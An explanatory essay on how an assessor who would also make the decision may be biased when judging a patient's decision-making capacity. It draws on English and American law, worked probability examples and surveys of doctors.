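# Bias in capacity assessment when the assessor would then make the decision

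## What decision-making capacity is and who judges it

Decision-making capacity ("capacity") is the ability to make a particular decision for oneself at a given time. It is questioned most often over medical treatment, but also over money, housing, wills and lawsuits. The assessor, who judges whether someone has capacity, may be a doctor, a social worker, a relative or a judge. If the assessor finds that the person lacks capacity, a substitute decision-maker decides instead. Often the assessor has already recommended a course that the person refuses, and would also be the substitute decision-maker.

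The modern idea of capacity developed alongside informed consent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, doctors and researchers in the second half of the twentieth century began to involve patients in decisions that they had previously made for them, and so needed a fair way to tell who could decide. A mistaken assessment either leaves someone who lacks capacity unprotected or takes away a capable person's control over part of her life.

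A person has or lacks capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. The American lawyer Thaddeus Pope writes in *Capacity (Competence) and Incapacity* that a patient with fairly severe cognitive problems may be able to agree to a drip in her arm but unable to decide about joining a clinical trial. She may still be able to choose who should decide for her. Drugs can leave her drowsy at noon and clear-headed by four, so a careful assessor assesses her when she is alert. The abilities needed for capacity come in degrees, but the assessor must find that she either has capacity or lacks it, because somebody has to have the final say. When a patient is close to the threshold, a small bias in the assessor's judgement can therefore change who makes the decision.

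### Two lists of abilities

Mrs Marsh, an invented patient, is 74 and diabetic and lives alone. She has come into hospital with gangrene in her left foot. Her surgeon recommends amputating below the knee and thinks she will probably die without the operation. She refuses. Patients like her appear throughout the literature. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment*, by the psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum (2007), begins with a 75-year-old diabetic woman with a gangrenous ulcer on the sole of her foot.

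In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 sets the test. Sam Boyle, in *Is the Wisdom of a Person's Decision Relevant to Their Capacity*, quotes the four things a person must be able to do: understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, and communicate the decision. A person who fails at any one of these counts as unable to make the decision. American practice uses a similar list, which Appelbaum and Thomas Grisso set out in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment* (1988). The two lists correspond as follows in Mrs Marsh's case.

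| What Mrs Marsh has to be able to do | English test | American practice |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp that the foot is gangrenous and that leaving it may kill her | Understand | Understanding |
| Hold on to that for long enough to decide | Retain | No separate heading |
| Believe that it is true of her own foot | No separate heading | Appreciation |
| Set the loss of a leg against the risk of death | Use or weigh | Reasoning |
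| Make her answer known | Communicate | Expressing a choice |

Some of these requirements are easier to meet than they seem. Under the *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice*, the statutory guidance of 2007, a short memory does not rule a person out if it lasts long enough to make the decision, and a blink can count as communication. The least clear requirement is that the person can "use or weigh" the information. The Code's example is a person with anorexia who understands the consequences of not eating, but whose compulsion may be too strong for that understanding to affect the decision.

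The difference between the two systems over "appreciation" matters less than one might expect, because a patient who does not believe that her foot is diseased can hardly weigh the danger of leaving it alone. In October 2026 an English judge, Mrs Justice Theis, ruled on a 59-year-old man with paranoid schizophrenia and a large pituitary tumour. He refused surgery because he was certain that he had no tumour and that new glasses would cure his trouble. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Responding appropriately to the physical health needs* (2026), that fixed belief meant that he lacked capacity to decide about the operation. An American assessor would have called it a failure of appreciation.

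English law also requires that the inability come from an impairment of, or a disturbance in, the person's mind or brain. Under the 2007 Code, assessors look for the impairment first. But *Mental Capacity Act / DOLS Codes of Practice Update*, by the barristers Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen (2025), explains that the Supreme Court has since held that assessors must start with whether the person can make the decision, and only then ask why not. The surgeon should therefore begin with what Mrs Marsh can do with the facts about her foot, and consider any signs of dementia in her notes afterwards.

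### The presumption of capacity and the unwise decision

Under section 1 of the Act, an adult is presumed to have capacity until someone establishes otherwise, so Mrs Marsh does not have to prove that she has it. In a borderline case, the assessor must be able to show that incapacity is more likely than not. American law also presumes that adults can make their own health care decisions.

The same section bars a finding of incapacity until people have taken all practicable steps to help the person decide. The government's *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* suggest a setting where the person feels comfortable, or an expert who can help them express their views. In one of the Code's invented scenarios, hospital staff conclude that a Mr Jackson, in shock after a traffic accident and making only noises and gestures, cannot decide about his treatment. A nurse recognises some of the gestures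 as sign language, and with an interpreter he turns out to have capacity to decide about any further treatment.

The presumption of capacity can also be used as an excuse not to assess someone. In *TDB v London Borough of Haringey* (2026), the first judge held that a council could assess a man's care needs without assessing his capacity, since the law presumed he had it and nothing gave cause for concern. The Court of Appeal disagreed. According to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Capacity, presumptions and doubts* (2026), Lord Justice Baker held that whenever there is reason to doubt the capacity of someone in that position, a suitably qualified professional must assess it before the council finishes its assessment of needs. The presumption therefore determines who has to prove what, but doesn't allow anyone to ignore a real doubt about capacity.

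Then there is the rule about unwise decisions. Nobody may treat a person as unable to decide "merely because he makes an unwise decision". A good deal hangs on "merely". The Code's easy case is a Mr Garvey, who has a history of mental health problems and wants to spend £2,000 of his savings on a camper van and six months around Scotland. His nurse worries about the break in his treatment. He has heard her out and understands the worry, and he may go. The harder case is Cyril, who has early signs of dementia, was always careful with money, and has just paid a door-to-door salesman nearly £300 for fresh fish. The purchase alone does not show incapacity, but it is out of character, and under the Code that can justify looking further. (His daughter does, and finds that he has also been overpaying his cleaner.)

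An unwise choice may therefore start an inquiry but cannot finish one. Judges have differed over whether it may count as evidence in between.

### One refusal, judged three ways

Lawyers distinguish three ways of judging capacity, and Mrs Marsh's refusal comes out differently under each.

Under the status approach, the assessor judges whether a patient has capacity solely by what kind of person she is, such as whether she has a diagnosis of dementia. Under the outcome approach, the assessor looks at what she chose. If she refuses an operation that would probably save her life, her choice seems unacceptable, so the assessor concludes that she lacks capacity. Under the functional approach, the assessor looks at how she reached her decision, so somebody has to talk to her.

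Suppose Mrs Marsh has early dementia, and consider two versions of her conversation with the surgeon. In the first, she says she expects to die from her diseased foot. She nursed her husband through two years of helplessness, does not want that for herself, and would rather have a few weeks at home. In the second, she repeats the surgeon's warning accurately, then describes the walks she will take once the foot has healed. (This version resembles a real case, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, of a confused elderly woman with gangrenous feet.) Her diagnosis and choice are the same in both versions, so the status and outcome approaches cannot distinguish them. Under the functional approach, she has capacity in the first version but probably lacks it in the second, because she does not believe that the danger applies to her.

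Two English court cases come close to this pair. In *Re C*, a leading case from the 1990s that Boyle discusses, a man with schizophrenia refused to let surgeons amputate his gangrenous foot. The hospital holding him under the Mental Health Act wanted a court to require the operation for his own protection. Mr Justice Thorpe asked whether the man could take in and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it. He found that the man could, and the refusal stood. The man with the pituitary tumour also had a diagnosis of schizophrenia and refused surgery that his doctors thought he needed, but he lost. The two men differed in whether they could believe what their doctors told them.

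Doctors often used to assume incapacity whenever a patient turned down treatment that they thought beneficial. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, rejected both older approaches in 1995. It objected that the outcome approach "penalises individuality and demands conformity", and that the status approach did not fit with encouraging people to take the decisions they can. The 2005 Act followed the functional approach. Northern Ireland's later statute is more explicit. Under its opening *Principles*, capacity depends solely on the listed abilities, and an assessor may not decide the question merely from a condition the person has. The English requirement of an impairment keeps a trace of the status approach, since a person with a healthy mind cannot fail the test however badly she reasons, but a diagnosis alone is never enough for someone to fail it.

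### From the doubt to the decision

Someone first has to doubt Mrs Marsh's capacity. The Code gives three usual grounds: her behaviour or circumstances raise doubt, another person voices a concern, or she has a diagnosed impairment and has already proved unable to make other decisions. The doubt might come from a nurse who hears her muddle the days of the week, from her daughter, or from the surgeon, who cannot understand why anyone would refuse.

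In England, the surgeon would then ordinarily assess her capacity. Under the Code, a doctor who proposes treatment must assess the patient's capacity to consent to it. The doctor can ask a psychiatrist for an opinion, and may need one in a complicated case, but the final judgement belongs to the person who intends to make the decision or carry out the action on the patient's behalf. Derbyshire County Council's *Mental capacity* gives the public the same rule, that the assessor should usually be the relative or professional who would be responsible for the decision if the person lacked capacity. Care England's *Care Planning Tool*, written for care providers, describes the assessor as generally the person who will act on the assessment.

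The Code's 2007 guidance on who assesses capacity still applies. Ruck Keene and colleagues listed the paragraphs of the Code that later case law has overtaken, and the list doesn't include those on who assesses. In the Haringey case, the Court of Appeal cited two of the paragraphs on who assesses by number and told councils to comply with them. One of the two gives the final judgement on capacity to whoever will act.

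The arrangement makes more sense for everyday care than for surgery. A care worker has to judge whether a resident can agree to a bath, and an hour later a district nurse has to judge whether he can agree to a new dressing. No health service could send an outside expert for every such decision. Relatives also assess capacity. In another of the Code's scenarios, a daughter talks to her 87-year-old father about moving into residential care, concludes that he understands the risks of staying where he is, and accepts that the choice is his.

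The surgeon needs only a "reasonable belief" that Mrs Marsh lacks capacity, which means that he has taken reasonable steps to find out and can give objective reasons. Operating on someone without consent can expose a surgeon to a claim for battery or to prosecution. The official commentary on the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* explains that section 5 protects him from that liability if he reasonably believes both that she lacks capacity and that the operation is in her best interests. He remains liable for negligence, and he cannot override a valid advance decision in which she refused this treatment while she still had capacity.

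If Mrs Marsh has capacity, her refusal must be respected, even if she dies as a result. If she lacks it, the decision depends on her best interests, and her refusal becomes one consideration among several. It should still carry considerable weight, because the Supreme Court has held that the purpose of the best interests test is to consider matters from the patient's point of view. Whoever decides must also consider whether a less restrictive option would do. If she earlier gave someone a lasting power of attorney over her health care, that person decides. Otherwise, for most treatment, the clinician in charge of it decides, and here that is the surgeon who recommended the operation and judged that she lacked the capacity to refuse it.

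Doctors can give most treatment without going to court if the professionals agree, nobody intends to impose treatment against the patient's wishes, and those close to her do not object. Mrs Marsh clearly refuses the amputation, so her hospital would very probably have to apply to the Court of Protection, which hears capacity cases in England and Wales. The man with the tumour came before a judge for a related reason. Mental Capacity Law and Policy notes that his surgery would need a good deal of restraint before and after. If a patient wavers and her relatives agree with the surgeon, a judge may never hear the case.

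In the United States, too, the treating clinician usually judges what Pope calls clinical capacity. But a doctor who finds it missing and cannot restore it must turn for a decision to the agent the patient named in advance or to another surrogate with legal authority, usually a relative. In an emergency, if no surrogate is available, the law presumes consent. Only a judge can declare a person legally incapacitated, and the judge then appoints a guardian to make either all her decisions or only those on stated matters. Most cases never reach a judge, and a clinician's assessment usually stands unless someone challenges it. If Mrs Marsh were American, her surgeon would judge her capacity and her daughter would decide about the operation on her leg. If the daughter consented but Mrs Marsh still refused, the surgeon would often need a court to find Mrs Marsh legally incapacitated before he could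 operate.

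## How disagreement can lead to a finding of incapacity

Even an honest and careful surgeon could be more likely to find that Mrs Marsh lacks capacity because she has refused the amputation. Had she agreed, perhaps nobody would have assessed her. He may now want stronger proof that she can decide. He may also interpret her answers differently, taking a flat "no" as a sign that she doesn't grasp how ill she is. Disagreement can therefore affect who gets assessed, how high the assessor sets the standard, and how he interprets the evidence, though these effects are not always mistakes.

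### Who gets assessed

In a hypothetical hospital with 1,000 patients, 200 lack capacity for the decision they face. A hundred patients disagree with their doctors, and 20 of them lack capacity. That is the same proportion as in the whole hospital, so disagreement in this example is not evidence about whether a patient has capacity. The doctors assess only the hundred who disagree, and they judge correctly 85% of those who have capacity and 85% of those who lack it.

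| | Patients who lack capacity | Patients who have capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 900 who agree, none assessed | 180 missed | 720 left to decide |
| 100 who disagree, all assessed | 17 identified, 3 missed | 68 left to decide, 12 overridden |

The doctors override 12 people who can in fact decide, all of whom disagreed with them. These 12 make up about 40% of the 29 patients the doctors find to lack capacity. The doctors also miss 183 people who lack capacity, 180 of whom agreed with them. They judge dissenters no more harshly than they would judge anyone else, so the whole imbalance comes from the choice of whom to assess.

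Assessing everybody wouldn't obviously solve the problem. The same doctors would then identify 170 of the 200 people who lack capacity, but they would also wrongly find 120 capable people incapable, ten times as many as before. Most of the extra 108 would probably get the treatment they had already accepted, so they would lose little beyond the right to decide. Some of the 180 compliant patients whom the doctors had missed may lose more, because someone who agrees to an operation without understanding it might have refused if she had understood.

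According to *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients*, busy clinicians often assume that a patient has capacity until the patient refuses treatment or is plainly confused or mentally ill, and this may be the best policy available to them. The legal scholar Paula Case reports in *Dangerous Liaisons* (2016) that several witnesses to a House of Lords committee in 2013 were worried that hospital doctors assessed capacity only when a patient said no.

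Comparisons with research interviews also suggest that clinicians overlook incapacity in patients who agree with them. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients* (Okai, Owen and colleagues, 2007) reviewed 37 papers, six of which compared clinicians' judgements with structured research interviews. In all six, the clinicians found fewer patients to lack capacity. The reviewers suggest that clinicians may not consider capacity when a patient accepts treatment, but also that they may lack time or training, or that the research interviews may overestimate incapacity. *Overestimating patients' capacity* (Lepping, 2011) cites a London study that estimated that at least 40% of medical inpatients lacked capacity and found that clinicians rarely noticed. These patients were seldom in conflict with their doctors, and if clinicians assess capacity mainly when patients disagree, they would miss the most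 incapacity in this group.

The invented hospital is an exaggerated case, though. Its doctors identify 17 of 200 incapable patients, or under 9%, while *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity* gives a figure of 42% for medical inpatients. So either real doctors also notice other signs, or patients who lack capacity disagree far more often than in the example.

A refusal also does not reliably lead to an assessment. Fundira, Jalloh and Krishnan (2026), in *Improving Capacity Assessments for Treatment Refusal in Psychiatry*, audited the records of 18 psychiatric inpatients in England. Five had refused a physical examination, a heart tracing or a blood test, and staff had not recorded a capacity assessment for any of them, though they may have done some without recording them. In *The challenges in monitoring and preventing patient safety incidents*, a consultant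 recalls accepting a man's refusal of cancer surgery until a specialist nurse asked the man what would happen without it and he had no idea. An earlier study, *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, examined whether doctors assess refusers more often, but its data could not answer the question.

A patient may find it hard to get out of a capacity assessment once it has begun. In *Capacity Reconceptualized*, Mirza and Appel (2024) point out that under the usual American criteria, a patient who declines to take part has failed to express a choice and so lacks capacity by default. Assessors are not always so strict. For *Difficult Capacity Cases*, Kane, Ruck Keene and colleagues (2022) interviewed 26 psychiatrists who work on general hospital wards in England, Scotland and New Zealand. One described a man who understood the purpose of every question but answered with little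 more than yes or no. The psychiatrist found that he had capacity, but remained uncomfortable about the finding.

### How much doubt is enough

An assessor is rarely certain. Let p be the probability, given everything he has learned, that the patient lacks capacity. If he finds her incapable and is right, he prevents a harm of size H. If he finds her incapable and is wrong, he overrides a capable person, and C measures that wrong. Taking as zero what would happen if he left the decision with her, a finding of incapacity does more good than harm on average when

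p × H > (1 − p) × C.

Moving the terms in p to one side gives p × (C + H) > C, and so

p > C / (C + H).

If C is 60 and H is 40, the threshold is 60/100, or 0.6, and a patient whose probability of incapacity is 0.5 keeps the right to decide. If the illness is deadlier, so that H is 90, the threshold falls to 60/150, or 0.4, and the same patient loses that right, although her abilities and the evidence about them have not changed.

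Next suppose that the assessor gains something for himself from a finding of incapacity, whether or not it is correct. It might be no more than the end of a tiring argument. Call this private benefit b. He now finds incapacity when p × H + b > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

p > (C − b) / (C + H).

With C = 60 and H = 40 as before, and b = 20, the threshold is again 40/100, or 0.4. So one assessor overrides the patient because she might die, another because it suits him, and they reach the same verdict on the same evidence. Nobody can tell from the verdict which of them was biased. The second assessor may not realize he is biased, since he can always point to the danger.

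A private benefit lowers the threshold by b/(C + H), so the drop is largest when the medical stakes are modest. With H at 90, the same benefit of 20 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to about 0.27, a smaller drop than the one from 0.6 to 0.4. If b is as large as C, the threshold reaches zero and the patient's decision will be overridden however much ability he shows. The benefit can also be negative. A psychiatrist told Kane and colleagues that nobody wants to treat an angry, antisocial person, and that staff find it easy to let such patients leave. If a team would be relieved to see a patient go, b might be −20, which raises the threshold to 0.8 and leaves the patient with the right to decide because nobody wants the trouble of protecting him.

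Disagreement affects the threshold by changing H. A surgeon who has recommended an operation already believes that going without it would do great harm. If the patient agrees to the operation, a finding of incapacity would change nothing, so H is close to zero and the threshold is close to 1. A doctor who thinks only about preventing the harms he can foresee therefore has no reason to question the capacity of anyone who agrees with him. He leaves out the harm to a patient who agrees but would have refused if she had understood.

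English law doesn't let the threshold vary in this way. Incapacity must be more likely than not, which sets the threshold at a probability of 0.5 and in effect treats the two mistakes as equally bad. Even people who should know the law disagree about whether more serious decisions require more ability. *5 Myths about Mental Capacity* (Ruck Keene, 2025) quotes Professor Chris Whitty telling a parliamentary committee that the more serious the decision, "the greater the level of capacity" a person needs. Margaret Flynn, who chairs the National Mental Capacity Forum, objected that the Mental Capacity Act doesn't require this.

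Several of the psychiatrists Kane and colleagues interviewed used a sliding scale. Others kept the required ability fixed but wanted more evidence of it when the danger was greater, which is closer to what the formula describes. Some were uneasy because a patient with some cognitive impairment who made a risky choice seemed to have to prove her own capacity. The practice can change results, whether or not it is right. One assessor found that a woman with anorexia and difficulty swallowing lacked capacity to decide what to eat. A speech therapist then established that certain foods were less likely to choke her than everyone had thought, and a psychiatrist found that she had capacity. Staff had also relaxed her mealtimes between the two assessments, but the psychiatrist thought the lower risk had mattered.

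In the American version that Mirza and Appel describe, the level of scrutiny depends partly on the stakes and partly on how closely the patient's decision matches the medical team's advice. A patient who disagrees can therefore face a harder test than the stakes alone would require. Mirza and Appel note that the threshold for accepting a treatment may be much lower than for rejecting it.

Changing the standard for capacity can greatly change how many patients are found to lack it. Marcó-García, Ariyo and colleagues (2024), in *Decision making capacity for treatment in psychiatric inpatients*, describe 215 inpatients whom researchers judged in two ways. Fewer than 2% were wholly incapable of consenting to treatment on a strict reading of scores from a standard interview, but about 35% lacked capacity under Irish legal criteria.

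### What a surprising choice is worth as evidence

Some of what looks like bias may be sound inference. If people who lack capacity make strange choices more often than other people do, then a strange choice is evidence of incapacity, and an assessor who ignored it would have less information to judge by.

Suppose that before hearing Mrs Marsh's decision, the surgeon would have put the chance that she lacks capacity at 20%. Suppose also that 20% of people who lack capacity would make a choice as odd as hers, compared with 10% of those who have capacity. Among 1,000 patients like her, 200 lack capacity and 40 of them make the odd choice, as do 80 of the 800 who have capacity. So 40 of the 120 patients who choose as she did, or 33%, lack capacity.

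The assessor is therefore right to doubt the patient's capacity more than he did before. But two in three such patients can still decide for themselves, and a 33% probability of incapacity is well below the 50% that English law requires. It is also below the 40% threshold of an assessor facing a grave danger, and exceeds only the 27% threshold of one who faces that danger and also has something to gain. A choice could raise a 20% suspicion above 50% on its own only if it were more than four times as common among people who lack capacity as among those who have it. These figures roughly support the rule that an unwise choice can prompt an inquiry into capacity but cannot settle it.

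The same correction makes little difference to the invented hospital. If disagreement were twice as common among patients who lack capacity as among those who have it, about 33 of the hundred dissenters would lack it instead of 20. The doctors would override ten capable people instead of twelve.

Okai and colleagues cite five studies in which patients who refused treatment lacked capacity more often than patients who accepted it. Selective assessment can't explain this result, because the researchers assessed both groups. However, an interviewer who knows that a patient has refused may rate her capacity lower for that reason. Blinding is the obvious protection, but only three of the 20 later studies that Marcó-García and colleagues reviewed used blinded evaluators. The link between refusal and incapacity is probably real, at least on psychiatric wards, but estimates of its exact size are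 not very reliable.

An assessor can also count the same fact twice. The surgeon began with odds of 1 to 4 that Mrs Marsh lacked capacity, and her strange choice to refuse doubled them to 1 to 2. Suppose he then interviews her and writes down, as a separate finding, that she "cannot weigh the risks", when his only ground is that she still refuses. He has doubled the odds again, to evens, so her refusal has raised his estimate from 20% to 50%, although he learned nothing new from the interview.

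An assessor should find out why a patient refuses treatment. Kane and colleagues report the case of an elderly man who refused painkillers on religious grounds, which made staff wonder whether he was psychotic. The psychiatrist learned that the man had been devout all his life and invited a priest, who thought the refusal fitted his faith. The man had capacity. Another patient seemed to be on a political hunger strike, but over several meetings the psychiatrist found that a delusion of persecution was behind it. The patient ate once medication had lifted the delusion. Both choices were odd enough to justify a closer look, but once the psychiatrist understood the reasons for them, their oddness should have had no further bearing on the assessment of capacity.

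It also matters whose expectations the choice upsets. If a meticulous man with Huntington's disease starts ignoring fire safety at home, that change from his own habits is evidence about his illness. Disagreeing with a doctor isn't strange in this sense, since capable people do it every day.

### When a refusal looks like a symptom

Many findings of incapacity require no interpretation. Banner and Szmukler (2013), in *‘Radical Interpretation’ and the Assessment of Decision-Making Capacity*, draw on a study of newly admitted psychiatric inpatients. Of those whom researchers judged to lack capacity, 60% plainly did not understand the treatment, could not remember it for long enough to decide, or could not make a choice. An assessor's opinion of the decision can most easily influence the finding in the other 40%. For example, a patient may refuse treatment because he believes that his doctors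 mean to hurt him. His refusal follows from his belief, so one assessor can say that he reasons well, and another that he fails to appreciate his situation. Banner and Szmukler accept that assessors must sometimes judge beliefs, but insist that disagreeing with a medical opinion is not in itself a failure to appreciate the facts.

When assessors treat disagreement as a symptom, they most often describe it as a lack of "insight". Psychiatrists use the term, broadly, for awareness of one's own illness. Case traces how it came to cover more. In the 1930s Aubrey Lewis defined it as a "correct attitude" to a morbid change in oneself. In 1990 Anthony David divided it into recognising that one is mentally ill, recognising certain experiences as symptoms, and complying with treatment. If compliance is part of insight, a patient who refuses treatment lacks some insight by definition, so an assessor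 who then treats lack of insight as lack of capacity is arguing in a circle.

Judges have sometimes come close to this circular reasoning and sometimes avoided it. QR, a woman with schizophrenia, refused to sign a tenancy for supported housing with 24-hour staff. The court accepted that she could conduct her own lawsuit but found that she lacked capacity to decide about the tenancy. It held that she could not understand what the tenancy was for because she did not believe she was ill. Case thinks she understood its purpose and disagreed with it. The judge himself called her reasons rational, and they included fear of the other tenants and of the male workers. JB, another woman with schizophrenia, avoided talking about the dangers of keeping a diseased leg. Mr Justice Peter Jackson called this an understandable human way of dealing with her predicament. He found that she lacked insight into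 her schizophrenia but still had capacity to refuse the amputation.

Gurbai, Fitton and Martin (2020), in *Insight Under Scrutiny in the Court of Protection*, found that 53 of 412 published judgments used the term "insight" and none defined it. They distinguish five meanings. A person said to lack insight might reject the diagnosis, fail to understand the problem, fail to see a risk, fail to see a need for care, or fail to see the value of treatment. The survey tempers Case's criticism, since few judgments tied insight directly to compliance, and a person who cannot see an obvious risk may well be unable to weigh it. But if an assessor writes only "lacks insight", the reader cannot tell whether the person lacks an ability or holds a different opinion. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence now tells practitioners in its guidance that capacity and insight are distinct,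 and that they must record what they mean by insight.

Marco-García and colleagues found that poor insight strongly and consistently predicted incapacity, except in patients with depression. Part of that correlation may arise because a measure of insight that counts compliance gives low scores to patients who refuse treatment. One small study in the review by Okai and colleagues included insight into the illness in its standard for capacity. Only 5% of its 40 voluntary patients had capacity, compared with roughly 70% in the typical study.

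A conscientious doctor may read a refusal this way because of what psychologists call motivated reasoning. Ziva Kunda, reviewing the experiments in 1990, argued that people who want to reach a conclusion still look for reasons that would satisfy a neutral observer, but they search harder for reasons that favour the conclusion and believe they are being objective. In a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez, volunteers tested their saliva with a paper strip for an enzyme deficiency that the experimenters had made up. The strip never changed colour. Volunteers who believed that this meant bad news took longer than the others to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test.

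An assessor can do the same with a patient. If she agrees with him, a few sensible answers will satisfy him, but if she refuses, he may ask again the next day. In the invented hospital, a capable patient had a 15% chance of failing an assessment. If doctors assess her up to three times, stopping as soon as she fails, and their errors are independent, her chance of losing the decision rises to 39%. Real repeat assessments share many errors, so the increase would be smaller. Repeating an assessment can be good practice, as it was with the hunger striker, but repeating it only when patients refuse creates bias.

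Outcome bias gives the assessor a motive to override a refusal. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that people rate the same medical decision, made on the same information, as worse when the patient dies than when the patient survives. An assessor who respects Mrs Marsh's refusal can therefore expect to be judged more harshly if she dies. If he wrongly overrides her and she lives, few people will examine his reasoning. Case adds that English courts award far more for letting a patient come to physical harm than for infringing her autonomy. Fear of being judged in hindsight thus acts like a private benefit from overriding her, a positive b, even for an assessor who wants nothing for himself.

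These were laboratory experiments, and none of them tested professional capacity assessors. Observations from practice are suggestive but limited. In *Tensions between policy and practice*, researchers watched professionals decide on psychiatric admissions. When the professionals agreed on a voluntary admission, the only patient they described as having capacity was a man who was willing to come in. The patients they recommended for detention had refused admission or asked to leave, and the professionals described all of them as not understanding their illness or their need for treatment. The researchers saw no formal capacity assessment. Those patients may also have been more ill, and there were too few cases to tell whether illness or disagreement explained how the professionals described them.

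The psychiatrists who spoke to Kane and colleagues recognised the temptation to find incapacity, both in others and in themselves. One described a hospital team that had looked after a motherless young man for years and had become something like his parents. The psychiatrist suspected that the team wanted him found to lack capacity to decide his end-of-life arrangements so that they could keep deciding for him. Another psychiatrist held strong views on late abortion and admitted to being tempted to find incapacity in women who asked for one, because it might save a baby's life. That psychiatrist left those assessments to a colleague.

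## Surveys and experiments on assessors' values

The psychiatrist who left late-abortion cases to a colleague had noticed a temptation, but other assessors may not notice theirs, and a few candid interviews can't show how often such temptations change a finding. Researchers have therefore surveyed large numbers of assessors about their values and standards, and shown several assessors the same patient. Much of this work concerns assisted suicide, in which a doctor prescribes a drug so that a patient can end her own life. Doctors disagree strongly about it, so if their values affect their judgements of capacity, the effect should be easier to see there than in most of medicine.

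### Opponents and supporters of assisted suicide

In 1997, researchers sent a questionnaire to 456 American forensic psychiatrists, who specialise in legal questions such as capacity. Of the 290 (64%) who replied, about three-quarters had assessed a patient whose refusal of treatment would have led to death. Two-thirds thought assisted suicide could be ethical in at least some circumstances, and the rest, about 99 people, thought it never could.

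The opponents wanted higher standards of capacity and more independent examiners for patients who ask for assisted suicide. They were less willing to let a substitute decision-maker consent to it for a patient, and more likely to say that anyone with a mood disorder automatically lacks capacity for this decision.

Strictness was common on both sides, though. Overall, 78% wanted a very stringent standard even if it excluded some people who have capacity, 73% wanted at least two examiners, and 58% thought that major depression should automatically rule capacity out. (An automatic rule of that kind is the status approach, which English law rejects.)

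The comparison also included only about 39 opponents, because the researchers first excluded the 70 psychiatrists who thought it unethical for psychiatrists to take part in these assessments at all, and 60 of those 70 were opponents. About 178 others remained. If 78% of these 217 people wanted a very stringent standard, that is about 169, at least 130 of whom were not opponents. So at least seven in ten of the remaining psychiatrists who accepted assisted suicide also wanted a very stringent standard.

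An opponent of assisted suicide might become even stricter about capacity without meaning to be unfair. The threshold for finding incapacity is C / (C + H), where C is the wrong of overriding someone who has capacity and H is the harm of leaving the decision to someone who lacks it. Supporters and opponents presumably agree that helping an incapable person to die would be terrible, so H is high for everyone. They are more likely to differ over C. A psychiatrist who thinks assisted suicide is wrong for anybody may feel that a capable patient loses little when he turns her down. If H is 90, cutting C from 60 to 10 lowers the threshold from 0.4 to 0.1, so he would find her incapable if he thought there was more than a 10% chance that she lacked capacity. He would then be judging how much her choice matters by whether he approves of it, which is close to the outcome approach.

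The psychiatrists were giving opinions about rules, so their answers don't show whether opponents of assisted suicide would actually find more patients incapable. Assessors' opinions could easily affect their findings, though, because the clinical evidence is often weak. In an earlier survey, only 6% of Oregon psychiatrists were very confident that they could tell from one consultation whether a mental disorder was impairing the judgement of a patient who asked for assisted suicide, and 51% were not at all confident.

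### Standards among Swiss doctors

A larger survey in Switzerland covered doctors of every specialty. Hermann, Trachsel and colleagues (2014), in *Medical decision-making capacity*, wrote to 3,500 senior physicians and analysed 763 replies. The 22% response rate was low, and doctors interested in the subject were probably more likely to answer. Surgeons and other hospital doctors were overrepresented, and few general practitioners replied.

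One set of questions asked what would make a doctor wonder about a patient's capacity.

| What the patient does | Doctors who would question capacity in most or all cases |
|---|---|
| Puts himself or others at immediate risk | 87.3% |
| Makes a decision that the doctor finds incomprehensible | 81.5% |
| Keeps changing his mind | 68.9% |
| Is desperate and at once accepts every treatment uncritically | 64.0% |
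| Says that he does not care about the decision | 63.3% |
| Leaves every decision to someone else for lack of confidence | 60.0% |
| Disagrees with the doctor's recommendation | 43.3% |

At least 38% of these doctors would usually question capacity after an incomprehensible decision but not after one they merely disagreed with. The questionnaire's example of an incomprehensible decision was a request for assisted suicide by someone with a treatable condition, which is much more extreme than refusing an operation. The 81.5% figure for incomprehensible decisions is therefore weak evidence of how doctors respond to ordinary refusals. The 43.3% figure for disagreement is more worrying, because people who have capacity so often disagree with their doctors.

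More doctors said they would question the capacity of a desperate patient who accepts everything than of a patient who disagrees with them. If they did so in practice, they would notice many of the compliant patients whom the doctors in the invented hospital missed. The comparisons with research interviews suggest that doctors often miss these patients. Doctors may also count a passing thought as "questioning" capacity. Nearly 64% said they often or always assess it implicitly during an ordinary consultation, while only 37% often or always set aside time to assess it explicitly.

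Hermann and colleagues then described a cancer patient whose capacity was in doubt. Chemotherapy gave him a 70% chance that the tumour would stop growing and not come back, and he would probably die within a few months without it. Of the doctors, 66.8% said they would require the same mental abilities whether he accepted or refused, and 31.7% said they would set a higher standard for refusing.

The third of doctors who set a higher standard for refusing the chemotherapy were not necessarily biased. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?* (Berens and Kim, 2022) reviewed 41 publications that argue for or against a risk-relative standard. It found that 22 supported requiring more ability for riskier choices, and 12 supported requiring only more evidence of that ability. Refusing the chemotherapy was much the riskier choice, so these doctors were applying a principle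 that most of the publications support. The Swiss answers are stronger evidence against the paper's claim that clinicians widely accept and use the stricter standard than they are evidence of bias.

Doctors' general principles were a poor guide to what they said about the case. Of those surveyed, 73.7% had agreed that the severity of the consequences matters when they judge capacity. Yet even among those who called it "very relevant", only 41% set a higher standard for refusing chemotherapy than for accepting it. Hermann and colleagues suggest that the case exposed the awkward implication that a patient could be capable of accepting treatment but not of refusing it. On a ward, a doctor meets only the patient who refused, and nothing prompts the doctor to ask what standard they would have applied if the patient had agreed.

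In a second question, the same patient had refused chemotherapy and now asked for assisted suicide, and 36.2% of the doctors wanted a higher standard than for the refusal. By refusing chemotherapy, he had given up a 70% chance of stopping the cancer. He was now likely to die within months, so with assisted suicide he would lose that time and any chance to change his mind. Slightly more doctors raised their standard for this smaller loss than for the refusal of chemotherapy. Perhaps they gave great weight to the irreversibility of suicide, but many seem to have been responding to their view of the act as well as to the danger.

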